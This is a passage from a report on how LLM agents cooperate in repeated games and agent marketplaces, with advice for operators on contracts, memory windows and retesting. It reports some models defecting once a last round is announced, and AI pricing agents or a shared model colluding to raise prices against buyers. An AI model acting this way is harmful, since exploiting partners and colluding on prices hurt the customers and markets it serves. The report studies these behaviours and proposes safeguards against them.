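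A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose a player who defects must pay their partner 2 points. In the same prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1. The contract requires someone who can verify what each agent did and collect the payment.

Contracts raised total payoffs but sometimes divided them unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. With a mediator, GPT-4o averaged only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to higher-scoring models, repetition, mediators and contracts all led to almost full cooperation. Mediators and contracts may therefore have the largest advantage over repetition in markets that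 still contain weaker models.

### Trials in agent marketplaces

Trials closer to real commerce provide little evidence about repeat dealing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long trial that NDTV dates to December 2025, agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. According to the Shopifreaks newsletter report *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

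Those totals do not separate repeat deals from first ones. The 69 employees form 2,346 possible pairs, so if they had been paired at random, only about seven pairs would have dealt more than once. The employees were also colleagues who would keep seeing each other, so they had a shared future whatever their agents did. Shopifreaks also reports that employees with weaker models got worse deals but did not seem to notice, which would have left them no reason to avoid the same partners next time.

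*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents search, negotiate and pay on behalf of users. It is designed to treat losses as the result of agents' mistakes rather than of misaligned incentives between agents and users, so it is a poor test of whether expecting future interactions keeps agents honest.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which customers depend on experts who know better than they do which service they need. In a version with reputation but no other safeguards, self-interested customers kept approaching experts even when doing so earned them less on average than staying out of the market. If customers do not leave, the prospect of losing them cannot discipline the experts. None of these results isolates the effect of expecting to meet the same partner again.

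### Choices for operators

An operator often decides whether agents know when a relationship will end. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stopped cooperating in an announced last round. If the end is uncertain, the prompt should not specify one. If a fixed end date is unavoidable, the last delivery needs a safeguard that does not depend on future business. One example is ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal that Gatta and colleagues describe. Under this proposal, a client's payment is held until an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it.

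The operator also chooses how much history an agent sees. In *The Memory Curse*, long records often reduced cooperation, though having no memory was usually worse. Tewolde and colleagues varied the window in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. With two rounds of history, agents scored 0.49 with the simple record and 0.54 with the extended one. With four rounds, they scored 0.42 and 0.41. There was no clear trend when the partner was fixed. A short window is a reasonable starting point, but it hides occasional cheating, so the operator should keep the full log outside the prompt for audits and disputes.

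Written lessons from past games can do more harm than raw records. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four models played several short games before a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons for the next one. These groups averaged 154 tokens in the final game, compared with 212 for groups that had played no earlier games. Groups that played the same games but received only bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, averaged 251. Some agents had learned from three-round games that cooperation was futile and applied that lesson to the longer game. A stored lesson should therefore include the expected length of the relationship it came from.

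A new model version can change an agent's behaviour while its name and record stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, for example, cooperated about equally overall but behaved differently in the last round. An operator should therefore retest after every model change. The test should use the deployment prompt, since one added sentence can completely change how a model plays. Pal and colleagues' five-question test needs only 250 one-letter answers per model, but an operator should add an announced last round and a longer history. A registry could also show the model version behind each rating.

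Lasting ties between agents are sometimes unwelcome. Tewolde and colleagues caution that cooperation within a group can harm everyone else, as when sellers collude. In the pricing experiments of Keppo and colleagues, hiding a rival's past prices from one of two sellers brought prices much closer to the competitive level. A marketplace that wants competition could therefore restrict access to rivals' histories and change which sellers bid against each other. Because the identifiers that make suppliers accountable to customers can also help rivals recognize and reward each other, the marketplace could also show bidders' names only to the auctioneer.

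Changing the bidders may not help if they all take advice from the same model. A provider that maximized its clients' total profit, as in the theory of Shaki and colleagues, would gain from raising all their prices even if the clients bid against each other only once. An auctioneer could test for this by recording which model each bidder uses and checking whether prices are higher when bidders share a model.
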